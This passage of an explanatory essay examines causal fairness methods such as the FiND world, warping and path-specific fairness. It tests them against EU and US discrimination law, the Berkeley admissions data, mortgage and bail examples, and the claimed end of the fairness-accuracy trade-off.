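The stronger legal case for the FiND world rests on the law's purposes rather than its wording. Lawyers distinguish formal equality, which applies the same rules to everyone, from substantive equality, which also addresses existing disadvantages. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, and sorts fairness metrics accordingly. A metric is "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly reproduced the existing data would satisfy it. Equal error rates are an example, because such a model makes no errors for either group. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because such a model violates it whenever the groups' base rates differ.

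Bothmann and colleagues classify their proposal as bias-transforming because the FiND world accounts for historical inequality and gradually reduces it. The classification is correct, and some legal texts have the same aim. Since 1994, Article 3 of Germany's Basic Law has also required the state to promote actual equality between women and men and to work towards removing existing disadvantages.

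But this sentence is addressed to the state, which can pursue the aim with childcare, pay rules or quotas for company boards. It doesn't follow that each lender has to pursue it in each loan decision. In an earlier article, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended a more moderate method than the FiND world. Their method, conditional demographic disparity, compares groups among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately matter. A bank could compare women and men within the same income band. Clara's lower income would then be visible to a court and open to challenge, but it would not automatically count as a wrong to undo.

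### US disparate-impact law in late 2026

American federal policy has moved towards formal equality. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

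In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The opinion's main objection is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid them. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court. The opinion keeps disparate impact only as a way of detecting practices that are likely to conceal intent, and it narrows each of the three steps:

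- An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements count as job related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The worker must also prove that an available alternative would serve the employer equally well and have less impact.

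The second demand conflicts directly with the FiND world. Most of the indirect effects that warping removes arise in schools, families and earlier jobs, before the decision-maker meets the applicant. Bothmann and colleagues want society to take responsibility for those effects and keep them out of the decision, whereas under the opinion employers would bear no responsibility for disparities they did not create. The demand is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where Duke Power lost even though the state's schools had produced much of the disparity.

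The National Law Review explains that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. Congress has not repealed the disparate-impact provisions it added to Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue under them. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, no court had taken up the opinion's new interpretations by the summer. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers, who might rely on it and lose in court.

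On 30 June the EEOC withdrew two of its guidance documents on voluntary affirmative action, one of which, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, had allowed employers to act against the lingering effects of earlier discrimination. In late October it rescinded its 2012 guidance on job applicants' arrest and conviction records. The largest withdrawal would be that of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The official agenda projected a final rule in November, effective in January 2027, but the National Law Review found that the agency had not yet issued the rule.

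Title VII doesn't cover loans, so Clara's American counterpart would rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that act covers disparate impact, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the lending rules.

### Warping as different treatment

The law doesn't require the FiND world, and it may also forbid the usual way of approximating it, because a bank that warps its records treats a file differently depending on the sex recorded in it. Emil earns 40,000 euros and has a 65% chance of repaying, below the 70% cut-off, so the bank refuses him a loan. If the same file listed him as female, the bank would warp his income to 50,000 euros, put his chance of repaying at 75% and lend to him. Under the test in *Bostock*, his sex is a cause of the refusal.

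Congress has dealt with a similar procedure before. The US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery to refer job seekers to employers. During the 1980s, many state offices reported each person's score as a percentile among Black applicants, Hispanic applicants or everyone else, depending on the person's group. A National Research Council panel defended such adjustments in 1989 because the test predicted job performance only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.3, and its use screened out a larger share of the Black applicants who would have done the job well than of the white ones. This was in effect a concern about unequal miss rates. Critics replied that people with the same answers got different scores because of their race.

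Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended the practice. It forbids employers and referral agencies to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Bothmann and colleagues do not discuss this history, so the comparison with warping is an inference from how the two procedures work. Suppose test scores average 100 in group A and 90 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each.

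| | Raw score | Percentile within group | Warped score, with group A as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant from group A | 103 | 62 | 103 |
| Applicant from group B | 95 | 69 | 105 |

The applicant from group A has the higher raw score. Both adjustments reverse the order, and with a single test and no confounders they always produce the same ranking, because each depends only on a person's position within their own group. An American employer who warped test scores by race or sex would therefore be doing almost exactly what section 106 prohibits. It is less clear whether a prediction based on a CV and work history counts as an "employment-related test". Section 106 does not apply to lenders, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has its own ban on considering sex in credit decisions.

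The reasoning in *Manhart* also poses a problem for warping. The bank credits each woman with the average loss for women of her rank, even if her employer always paid her the same as the men. That average may be a true generalisation about women, but the Court didn't let the pension fund apply such a generalisation to individuals. A defender can reply that the fund was burdening women, while the bank is correcting a burden. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), though, the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives members of majority and minority groups the same protection, which makes that reply difficult to sustain in employment cases.

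Decision-makers can try to avoid the problem by correcting for something other than the protected attribute. Montgomery County in Maryland admits pupils to its selective middle schools by a lottery among those with high enough test scores, and it requires higher scores from pupils at more affluent schools. The procedure resembles within-group scoring with the school's wealth in place of race. A group of parents says that the county designed it to disadvantage Asian American children. The lower courts dismissed their case because those children were not underrepresented compared with the pool of applicants. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (PRRAC 2026). The justices will consider whether proving that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminates requires showing disproportionate harm,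 according to Balingit (2026) in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*. The case could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. If the parents win, even corrections that never record anyone's race will be easier to challenge.

EU law gives more room. Regoli and colleagues list as an open question whether developers may discriminate directly to prevent indirect discrimination, and the EU's rules on positive action partly answer it. The directive on goods and services lets member states keep or adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to sex, and the EU's treaties contain a similar provision for working life. But the Court of Justice has set limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women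 were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because an individual man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required a university to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better qualified man unless the difference in qualifications was very large. The EU's 2022 directive on company boards, which sets targets for June 2026, stays within these limits by giving priority to the underrepresented sex only among equally qualified candidates.

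The outcome then depends on how a court measures qualification. Bothmann and colleagues would say that Clara, at 75% in the FiND world, is better qualified than Emil, at 65%, and that lending to her involves no preference. In the rulings, courts compare candidates as they are, and on that measure the bank has passed over a better-qualified applicant for a less qualified one, as in *Abrahamsson*. A European court would probably treat warping as positive action and ask whether a law authorises it, whether it is proportionate, and whether Emil can have his own circumstances considered. A bank that warps every woman's file by formula would struggle to meet the last condition.

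The same calculation raises fewer legal problems when nobody's loan depends on it. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* proposes that warping can also be used just to identify the people whom discrimination has harmed most. If a bank learned this way that most of women's disadvantage came through its minimum-income rule, it could look for another rule that predicts repayment equally well and apply it to both Clara and Emil. The law on indirect discrimination already gives it a reason to do so. The EU's AI Act also allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but this permission doesn't settle whether they may then adjust anyone's score.

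## Should every effect of a protected attribute be removed?

A legal system that lets a removal firm keep a justified lifting test allows some effects of sex to remain, whereas the FiND world removes them all. With men as the baseline, Clara's chance of repaying rises from 60% to 75% in the FiND world. Someone who thinks the bank may count her income, whatever caused it, would remove only the direct effect of her sex. That would raise her chance to 65%, still below the 70% cut-off.

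This narrower standard, path-specific fairness, requires only that the effects judged wrongful be absent. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines it using a partial swap. We change the person's group, let the change affect the decision only through the wrongful paths, and check whether the decision stays the same. For Clara, we would enter "man" in the equation for repayment and "woman" in the equation for income. If every path is wrongful, the partial swap becomes the full swap of counterfactual fairness.

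### Nabi and Shpitser's fair world

Nabi and Shpitser (2018) wrote of a "fair world" in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, four years before the first version of *What Is Fairness?* appeared. They define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive feature along "disallowed" paths, and they think the setting determines which paths those are. A fitness test may reasonably keep more women than men out of construction work, but it would be discriminatory in hiring accountants. For the construction job, they allow the path from gender through the fitness test. They disallow the direct path and the influence of how many children an applicant has, because bearing children should not harm women's careers. However, their formula for the effect to be removed measures the path through the fitness test, which they have just allowed, so it needs correcting before use.

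Once somebody has chosen the paths, finding the fair world becomes a statistical problem. Let p be the real distribution of features and outcomes. Among all distributions in which the wrongful effect is zero, Nabi and Shpitser look for the one, p\*, that is closest to p by Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p‖p\*) = Σ p(z) log [p(z) ÷ p\*(z)]

The sum runs over every combination z of features and outcome. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when p\* gives a low probability to things that are common in reality. The fair world therefore departs from the real one only as far as it must. A bank doesn't know p, so in practice it fits a model to its records under one extra condition:

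maximise L(data; α) subject to ε<sub>l</sub> ≤ g(data) ≤ ε<sub>u</sub>

Here α is the model's parameters, L is the likelihood (how probable the records are under the model), g is the estimated effect along the wrongful paths, and the two ε are the limits on g that society will tolerate.

If we choose the closest distribution, the baseline again depends on the make-up of the records. Among borrowers earning 40,000 euros, women like Clara and men like Emil both get 62.5% if half of those borrowers are men, and 64% if four fifths are.

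New applicants are harder to handle because they come from the real world, so their files reflect the effects that p\* lacks. Nabi and Shpitser use only the entries whose distribution is the same in both worlds and average over the others. With their simplest estimator, the bank would still use a female applicant's sex but replace her income with an average over women's incomes. The following table applies this rule to the four applicants, assuming that the personal part averages zero in both groups and that men are the baseline.

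| Applicant | Income | Real chance | Direct effect removed, own income | Direct effect removed, average income | All effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 40 | 60% | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| Jonas | 50 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Ruth | 50 | 70% | 75% | 65% | 85% |
| Emil | 40 | 65% | 65% | 75% | 65% |

If the bank uses the average income for each applicant's sex, it refuses Ruth and lends to Emil, who earns less than she does, because women earn less on average. Nabi and Shpitser admit that they ignore known information about the applicant and consider this unavoidable. But here it means judging Ruth by the average for women, which most people would want a fairness rule to prevent. Two of their other estimators also leave out sex, and would give all four applicants the same figure.

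They tried the method on two data sets. For the COMPAS records, they allowed race to influence the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. Without a constraint, the direct effect of being African-American instead of Caucasian multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. They also imitated Northpointe's scores with a model that did not use race, estimated a ratio of 2.1, and judged Northpointe's model severely discriminatory. That verdict is doubtful because a score calculated only from prior convictions, age and gender can't change with race once those are fixed, so race has no direct effect on it in their diagram.

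Bothmann and colleagues also removed the path through priors when they warped the same records. The two groups of researchers disagree about what a criminal record reflects. Counting all of it is reasonable if it reflects only what a person did, but if it also reflects where police patrol, some of it should be treated as a wrongful effect.

The second data set, Adult, contains US census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars. Nabi and Shpitser disallowed the direct effect of gender and its effects through marital status, which together multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. Constraining these effects reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. About three quarters of the people in the data earn less than 50,000 dollars, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would have been more accurate. Accuracy probably fell because the rule for new applicants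 left the constrained model with little more than gender, age and nationality. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) adds that the Adult data do not meet the conditions that guarantee such effects can be estimated.

### Resolving variables and the Berkeley admissions

Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, mark variables instead of paths. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A path from the attribute to the decision is then a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. If income is the only resolving variable, the bank may count Clara's salary against her, but no other effect of her sex.

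Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) addresses the problem with new applicants by correcting only the parts of a person's data that result from the unfair causal paths and keeping the rest. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) proposes a simpler method, building an ordinary predictor from the features already known to be fair and the fair background factors behind the others. Under either method, Ruth's own income still counts in her favor, and she gets her loan.

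The standard example of a disputed resolving variable comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973, its graduate programmes admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) examined each department separately and found that most had not favoured men. The figures for the six largest departments are below.

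| Department | Men applying | Men's admission rate | Women applying | Women's admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while more than 90% of the women applied to the other four. If every department had admitted women at the same rate as men, 30.2% of the women would have been admitted, almost exactly the share who actually were. So these six departments did women no harm overall if the choice of department is a resolving variable. Otherwise, sex lowered the women's admission rate by 14 percentage points.

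We can't decide which of these to believe from the arithmetic alone. A professor in department F could say that her committee chose fairly among the people who applied, and that nobody forced women to apply there. Bickel and colleagues thought that earlier schooling and socialisation had steered women towards crowded fields with less funding. The university also decides how many places each department gets, and could have given more to the ones that women wanted to enter. The committees are responsible for the direct path and the university for part of the indirect one, so both complaints can be sound.

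Removing every effect of sex is of little use to the admissions committees. In a world where sex has no effect, many of the women who applied to department F would have applied to department A instead, but department F can't admit them to A. Removing every effect could help the university, which might ask how many places it would offer in each field if women and men applied in the same pattern.

The figures also don't measure how qualified the applicants were. The 108 women who applied to department A may have been exceptionally strong, in which case an admission rate of 82% could have been too low. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* notes that separating the two paths usually requires the unrecorded influences on each variable to be independent. Ambition or good advice could easily violate this requirement by affecting both where a woman applies and whether she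 gets in.

### Can we separate the paths?

The size of a path's effect can depend on whose attribute we imagine changing. The lending example was built so that each path contributes a fixed number of points, which we can keep or remove, but in the Berkeley admissions data the effect isn't fixed. If the departments had admitted women at men's rates, the share of women admitted would have barely changed. If they had admitted men at women's rates, 51.6% of the men would have been admitted instead of 44.5%, because most of the men applied to departments where women had the higher admission rate. The direct effect of sex is therefore almost zero for women and about 7 points for men.

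Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, warns against reading path-specific effects as independent contributions that add up to a total. A path-specific effect is the result of letting a change in the protected attribute pass along some causal paths while blocking it on others, and it can depend on the direction of the change. So a rule requiring a bank to "remove the direct effect" is incomplete unless it also specifies the value of the attribute from which the change starts.

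Sometimes no amount of data will separate the paths. Suppose that being a woman makes career breaks more likely, and that a break lowers both salary and savings. Suppose also that society considers the path through salary wrongful, because employers punish breaks unfairly, but accepts the path through savings. To remove only the salary path, we have to imagine a woman whose savings reflect the break she would have taken as a woman, and whose salary reflects the break she would have taken as a man. Statisticians call the career break a "recanting witness" because it has to take different values on the two paths. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, adopt the earlier result that a path's effect can be determined from data only if there is no such variable. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*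 (2024) states this result for any model whose background factors are independent.

When a recanting witness made an effect impossible to estimate, Zhang, Wu and Wu removed arrows from the causal diagram until they could estimate it. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success", since the altered diagram no longer describes the world where the discrimination takes place. They prefer to measure more variables, calculate a range of possible values for the effect, or remove the combined effect of a larger set of paths, if it can be estimated from the data. The larger set is a safe substitute only if all the effects in it go in the same direction, because otherwise a benefit through one path can hide a harm through another.

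Someone who removes every effect of a protected attribute never has to decide which part of a career break to correct for and which part to leave. This is a practical advantage of the FiND world that its supporters could emphasize more.

### Privilege scores, path by path

Bothmann and colleagues have nevertheless built a tool that divides the total. In *Privilege Scores*, they take Amina, the invented mortgage applicant with a chance of repaying of 0.30 in the real world and 0.97 in the fair one, and split her privilege score of −0.67 into three parts:

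- Her field of study accounts for −0.25. She has no degree in science or technology, and in the fair world she would be more likely to have one.
- Her job accounts for −0.12, because she would be more likely to hold a leading position.
- The remaining −0.30 appears when the bank replaces the model trained on real records with the one trained on warped records.

Bothmann and colleagues calculate the first two figures using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. They remove the arrows from gender one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each removal adds. Suppose correcting Amina's field of study first adds 0.20, and correcting her job then adds 0.17. In the other order, the job adds 0.07 and the field adds 0.30. Field of study then gets the average of its two values, 0.25, and the job gets 0.12. The averages always add up to the right total, but the 0.25 is a convention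 for dividing a combined effect, and no single change to Amina's life would produce it.

The bank in the example wants to keep the effects that run through Amina's career. To work out what her chance ought to be, it needs the difference between the two models for Amina as she is. The remaining 0.30 is the difference for a woman with Amina's corrected features, so the bank can't add it to her real 0.30 to get 0.60. A second version of the split in the same paper gives the difference the bank needs, and its numbers are generally different.

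The remainder is also hard to interpret because it includes the direct effect of gender, effects through anything the bank did not record, and any errors in the two models. Bothmann and colleagues divide it into a shift of +0.1 that applies to everybody and a part specific to people like Amina, which is −0.4. By their definition, a positive shift means predictions are higher on average in the real world, but they describe it the opposite way.

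They applied the scores to real mortgage applications from 2022. Among the 14,758 applications in Louisiana, those from non-white applicants had an average score of −0.249. Loan size accounted for −0.033 of this, loan purpose for −0.024 and the applicant's debts for −0.010, which leaves almost three quarters in the remainder. Comparing applicants with the same recorded features, they estimated white applicants' advantage at 22 points in Louisiana, 10 in Wisconsin and 4 in New York County.

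The target in these data is whether the applicant received the loan, not whether they repaid it. The scores therefore measure how race affected lenders' decisions, not applicants' merit. The diagram also omits credit history, which could account for some of the remainder. Bothmann and colleagues leave open whether the remainder comes from unrecorded variables or from lenders treating race itself as a reason.

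The results for 22,407 law students are different. Black students' predicted chance of passing the bar exam was 14.9 points lower than in the fair world, and 11.1 of those points came through their scores on the law school entrance test. The remainder was only 1.5 points. Bothmann and colleagues infer that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise scores on that test. Such policies would help if the scores reflect skills that lawyers need and the policies improve those skills. A coaching course that taught only test technique could close the gap in scores without helping anyone pass the bar.

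### Reoffending, diagnosis and disability

Suppose a law school wants to give extra tuition to the students most likely to fail the bar exam. It should use their real chances of passing, because the tuition is meant for students who will probably fail in this world, including those who would have passed easily in a fairer one. Any defensible use of the FiND world must therefore be limited to certain decisions. Three kinds of case raise the further question of whether the FiND world should remove only some effects of a protected attribute.

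Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores sex overstates women's risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) showed that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted a risk tool's use of gender because it made the tool more accurate.

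In a hypothetical group of defendants with identical records, four fifths are men. The men have a 60% chance of a new arrest and the women 45%. A formula that ignores sex gives everyone 57%, so a court that detains anyone above 50% detains the women too. In a FiND world with men as the baseline, everyone is at 60% and the women are still detained. With women as the baseline, everyone is at 45%, and the court releases the men even though 60% of them will have a new arrest.

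Defenders of the FiND world can reply that society does not have to protect sex in bail decisions. Bothmann and colleagues did not protect it in their own COMPAS experiment, so its effect on rearrest remains after the warping. A woman with a 45% chance of rearrest can then complain that a score of 57% is wrong about her, and that the court's treatment of her is descriptively unfair.

This reply leaves too many effects of sex in place. If police are quicker to arrest a man than a woman for the same offence, part of the 15-point difference comes from policing, and taking sex off the list of protected attributes leaves that part in the men's scores too. A supporter of path-specific fairness can keep the effect of sex on offending and reject its effect on arrest, though the two cannot be separated using arrest records alone.

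Defenders of the path-specific view must also explain why, if accuracy justifies using sex, it doesn't justify using race wherever race improves a prediction. The best answer is that admissibility depends on the history behind an effect, not on accuracy. Higher arrest rates among black Americans partly reflect injustices done to them, whereas nobody has shown that men offend more often because society has wronged them. However, people argue about history at least as much as they argue about statistics.

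Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness on Principal Stratum*, limit the fairness requirement to certain people rather than to certain causal paths. They require a prediction to ignore the protected attribute only for individuals whose own outcome it does not affect. For example, a defendant who would stay out of trouble as a man or as a woman should get the same score either way. Courts cannot identify these people, so Li and colleagues calculate statistical bounds. Whatever its merits for bail, the proposal reverses the priorities of the FiND world. It does not protect a woman who defaults only because employers underpaid her, since her sex changed her outcome, yet warping is supposed to correct cases like hers.

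In medicine, removing every effect of sex would be absurd. About 99% of people who develop breast cancer are women. A doctor who estimated risk as if sex had no effect on the disease would send men for pointless scans or miss tumours in women. The reply that sex is not a protected attribute here is much more convincing than it was for bail. Treatment should depend on medical need, and hardly anyone thinks a difference in need should be ignored just because sex caused it.

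Some medical effects of sex do call for correction. Doctors who suspect a heart attack measure troponin in the blood, and healthy women have less of it than healthy men. On one common test, the upper limit of the normal range is 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men, so a woman with an abnormal reading of 25 would be judged healthy by the men's limit. Warping would correct this mistake by moving her to the reading of a man of the same rank, perhaps 45. But it would also give her a man's chance of a heart attack at that reading, and heart attacks are more common among men. Her doctor needs to correct the reading but leave the effect of sex on the disease alone, which means choosing between paths.

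Disability is an even harder case for removing every effect, because the usual remedy is to change something in the real world. Suppose a blind man applying for a call-centre job can handle 2 calls an hour without software, 9 with a program that reads the screen aloud, and 10 if he could see. In the FiND world, he would handle 10. If an employer hires him on that basis but doesn't buy the software, he will handle only 2 and be frustrated.

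Legally, the 9 is generally the number that matters. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a worker is qualified if he can do the essential parts of the job with or without reasonable accommodation, and an employer who refuses such an accommodation discriminates unless providing it would impose an undue hardship. This also means judging the worker by a world other than the present one, but the employer can bring that world about by buying a program. If the same man applies to drive a bus, no reasonable accommodation will make him safe on the road, and judging him by how well he would drive if blindness had no effects would endanger passengers.

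Supporters of removing every effect can reasonably reply that imagining a world without obstacles such as stairs and unreadable forms helps us notice them. Many disability activists argue that these obstacles disable people more than their bodies do. An employer who looks only at present performance sees 2 calls an hour and never thinks of the software. But this argument justifies removing only the effects of such obstacles, not those of blindness itself, so it supports a fair world with admissible effects.

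### A definition with exceptions

Leininger and colleagues report that *What Is Fairness?* now provides such a definition, an adjusted version of the FiND world for cases in which society considers certain path-specific effects admissible. They use the strict version to keep the presentation simple, and describe the extension as straightforward once suitable methods for altering the data are available. That is optimistic, because where a recanting witness exists, the bank may be unable to estimate the adjusted world even with perfect records.

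The adjusted version makes the theory more plausible but weakens its legal argument. Bothmann and colleagues had argued that removing only some effects falls short of what many current laws require. If that is right, a bank governed by those laws could never use the adjusted version. If the bank may use it because the law allows some effects to be justified, then the law never required removing them all. Bothmann and colleagues also note that norms may change, but this only helps with what a future law might require.

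A more modest legal argument is still defensible, in which removing every effect could be the default and anyone who wants to keep an effect would bear the burden of proof. This resembles the law on indirect discrimination, under which a bank must justify a rule that disadvantages women. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) shows how part of the justification might work, by estimating how much accuracy a decision-maker loses when it removes the effect along each path. A bank that claims to need the path through income would have to show that removing it makes predictions of repayment noticeably worse. This would establish whether the path is useful to the bank, but a court would still have to decide whether that usefulness justifies the disadvantage to women.

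The strongest reason for keeping the strict version is that lenders would be the ones asking for exceptions, and they have an incentive to call an effect legitimate when keeping it is profitable. Amina's bank, for example, wants an exception for her career. A rule without exceptions gives lenders less room to argue. The effects they want to exempt also tend to result from discrimination. A woman may choose a field because it seemed to be the only one that welcomed her, and counting that choice against her repeats the original wrong.

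The strict version also has exceptions, since it handles bail and breast cancer by taking sex off the list of protected attributes. That would permit too much in Nabi and Shpitser's example of a construction firm, which needs to use a strength test that more men than women pass. If sex were no longer protected in construction, the firm would be allowed to use the test, but it would also be allowed to reject a woman for having children or for being a woman.

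## Accuracy, conflicting fairness criteria and real consequences

A bank that follows a society's wish to remove some or all effects of sex will sometimes lend to people who are less likely to repay than others it refuses. Leininger and colleagues argue that the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy is an illusion, because fairness does not reduce accuracy if the bank trains and tests its models on data from the FiND world. Under the same condition, the conflict between fairness criteria also disappears. Their proof is short and correct, but it concerns repayments in an imagined world rather than borrowers' actual repayments and defaults.

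### Why the criteria agree in the FiND world

Suppose the protected attribute A is independent of the features X and the target Y taken together. Every combination of features and outcome is then equally common in any two groups a and a′:

P(X = x, Y = y | A = a) = P(X = x, Y = y | A = a′)

If a model calculates its prediction Ŷ from X alone, every combination of prediction and outcome must also be equally common:

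P(Ŷ = ŷ, Y = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ, Y = y | A = a′)

For a court tool there are four such combinations: flagged and rearrested, flagged and not rearrested, not flagged but rearrested, and neither flagged nor rearrested. All three criteria compare numbers calculated from the share of a group in each combination. The share of people flagged is the sum of two of these shares, the false positive rate is one share divided by the total for people not rearrested, and precision is one share divided by the total for people flagged. If the four shares are the same in both groups, so are all these numbers, and the model satisfies demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity at once. The impossibility theorem has an exception for equal base rates, which the FiND world has.

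The words "taken together" are needed because savings and repayment can each be independent of sex while their combination is not. This happens if half of women and half of men have savings, women repay only if they have savings, and men repay only if they don't. A model that predicts repayment for everyone with savings is then right about every woman and wrong about every man. In this example sex still determines whether a person with savings repays, which the FiND world rules out. Leininger and colleagues get joint independence from their causal diagram, in which no arrow runs into the protected attribute and, in the FiND version, none runs out of it.

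That diagram assumes slightly more than the definition of the FiND world, which only excludes effects of protected attributes on the target. If sex still influenced height, and a developer mistakenly included height in the model, predictions could differ between women and men even though their repayments did not. The diagram also rules out any common cause of race and repayment, such as birthplace.

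Where the assumptions hold, every model that uses only FiND features already meets the three criteria, so requiring them excludes none of these models and can't lower accuracy.

### Simulated borrowers and Wisconsin mortgages

Leininger and colleagues first tested the claim on 25 simulated data sets of 10,000 loan applicants each, split evenly between two groups. They generated a real and a FiND version of each data set, then tried to recover the FiND version from the real one with warping and fairadapt, the two methods that move people to the same rank in the other group. Their second test used 83,808 applications for home loans made in Wisconsin in 2022, of which 94.8% came from White applicants and 5.2% from Black applicants. Lenders approved 67.9% of the White applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants. The model's inputs were the loan amount, the purpose of the loan, the debt ratio,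 age and gender.

In the table, each fairness score is 1 minus the difference between the two groups, so 1 means no difference. The AUC measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative outcome. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Data used for training and testing | Demographic parity | False positive rates | Miss rates | Predictive parity | AUC |
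|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, real | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Simulation, FiND | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.897 |
| Simulation, fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.886 |
| Simulation, warped | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.893 |
| Mortgages, real | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| Mortgages, fairadapt | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.712 |
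| Mortgages, warped | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.713 |

In the mortgage data, either method raises all four fairness scores to between 0.97 and 1 and barely changes the AUC. In the simulation, predictive parity is already almost perfect in the real data and falls slightly after warping, but the gaps on the other fairness criteria nearly close.

In a further experiment, Leininger and colleagues changed only the test data. They trained eleven models on the original records, each with a larger penalty than the last for a gap between the groups' average predictions. On real test data, the AUC fell as the gap closed, which is the familiar trade-off. On FiND test data, and on data altered by warping or fairadapt, the AUC rose. They conclude that the altered data approximate the FiND world, and that practitioners no longer have to choose between fairness and performance.

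### What the scores were measured against

Leininger and colleagues trained and tested each model in the table on data from the same world. The AUC of 0.716 therefore measures how well one model reproduces lenders' decisions, and the 0.713 measures how well another reproduces decisions that warping partly rewrote. Warping raised the recorded approval rate of Black applicants from 48.6% to 67.9%, exactly the White rate, and did not change White applicants' records. With about 4,360 Black applicants, this amounts to turning roughly 840 refusals into approvals. A model trained and tested on records with equal approval rates will very probably show demographic parity, so the high parity scores mainly confirm that the alteration worked as designed.

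The steady AUC is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from comparing pairs of applicants, one approved and one refused, and given the approval rates and group sizes, both applicants are White in almost nine out of ten pairs. Because warping left White applicants' records unchanged, its effect on the other records could hardly have changed the AUC much. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. A model that scored everyone 15 points too high would have the same AUC as a correct one, although Bothmann and colleagues count this kind of error as a failure of accuracy.

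The experiment with the eleven models has a similar limitation. Suppose someone picked 840 refused Black applicants at random and marked them as approved. Models that gave Black and White applicants similar scores would probably do better on those records too, because the approval rates would again be equal. A rising AUC is therefore a sign of equal base rates, and doesn't show that warping changed the right applicants' outcomes. Leininger and colleagues also infer from equal rates that race no longer affects the outcome, but rates can also be equal because opposite effects on different people cancel out.

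They argue that models should be tested on altered data because the original records are biased, and a model can score higher on those records by copying the bias. This is convincing when the records are wrong about what happened, as arrest records are when police miss most offences. Correcting the labels then makes a model more accurate about the real world, and the trade-off really was an illusion. But the FiND world also changes correct labels, as in Clara's case, and a model trained on the changed labels will be wrong about how many women like her repay.

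As Leininger and colleagues note, the target in the mortgage data is the lender's approval, not the borrower's repayment, so the data can't be used to distinguish these two cases. If lenders turned away Black applicants who would have repaid, the 840 rewritten decisions may be better predictions of repayment than the originals. If the refused applicants would have defaulted more often, somebody would have lost money on the new loans. The experiment is compatible with either case, so it doesn't show that fair lending in Wisconsin would cost nothing.

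### A loan that breaks even on paper

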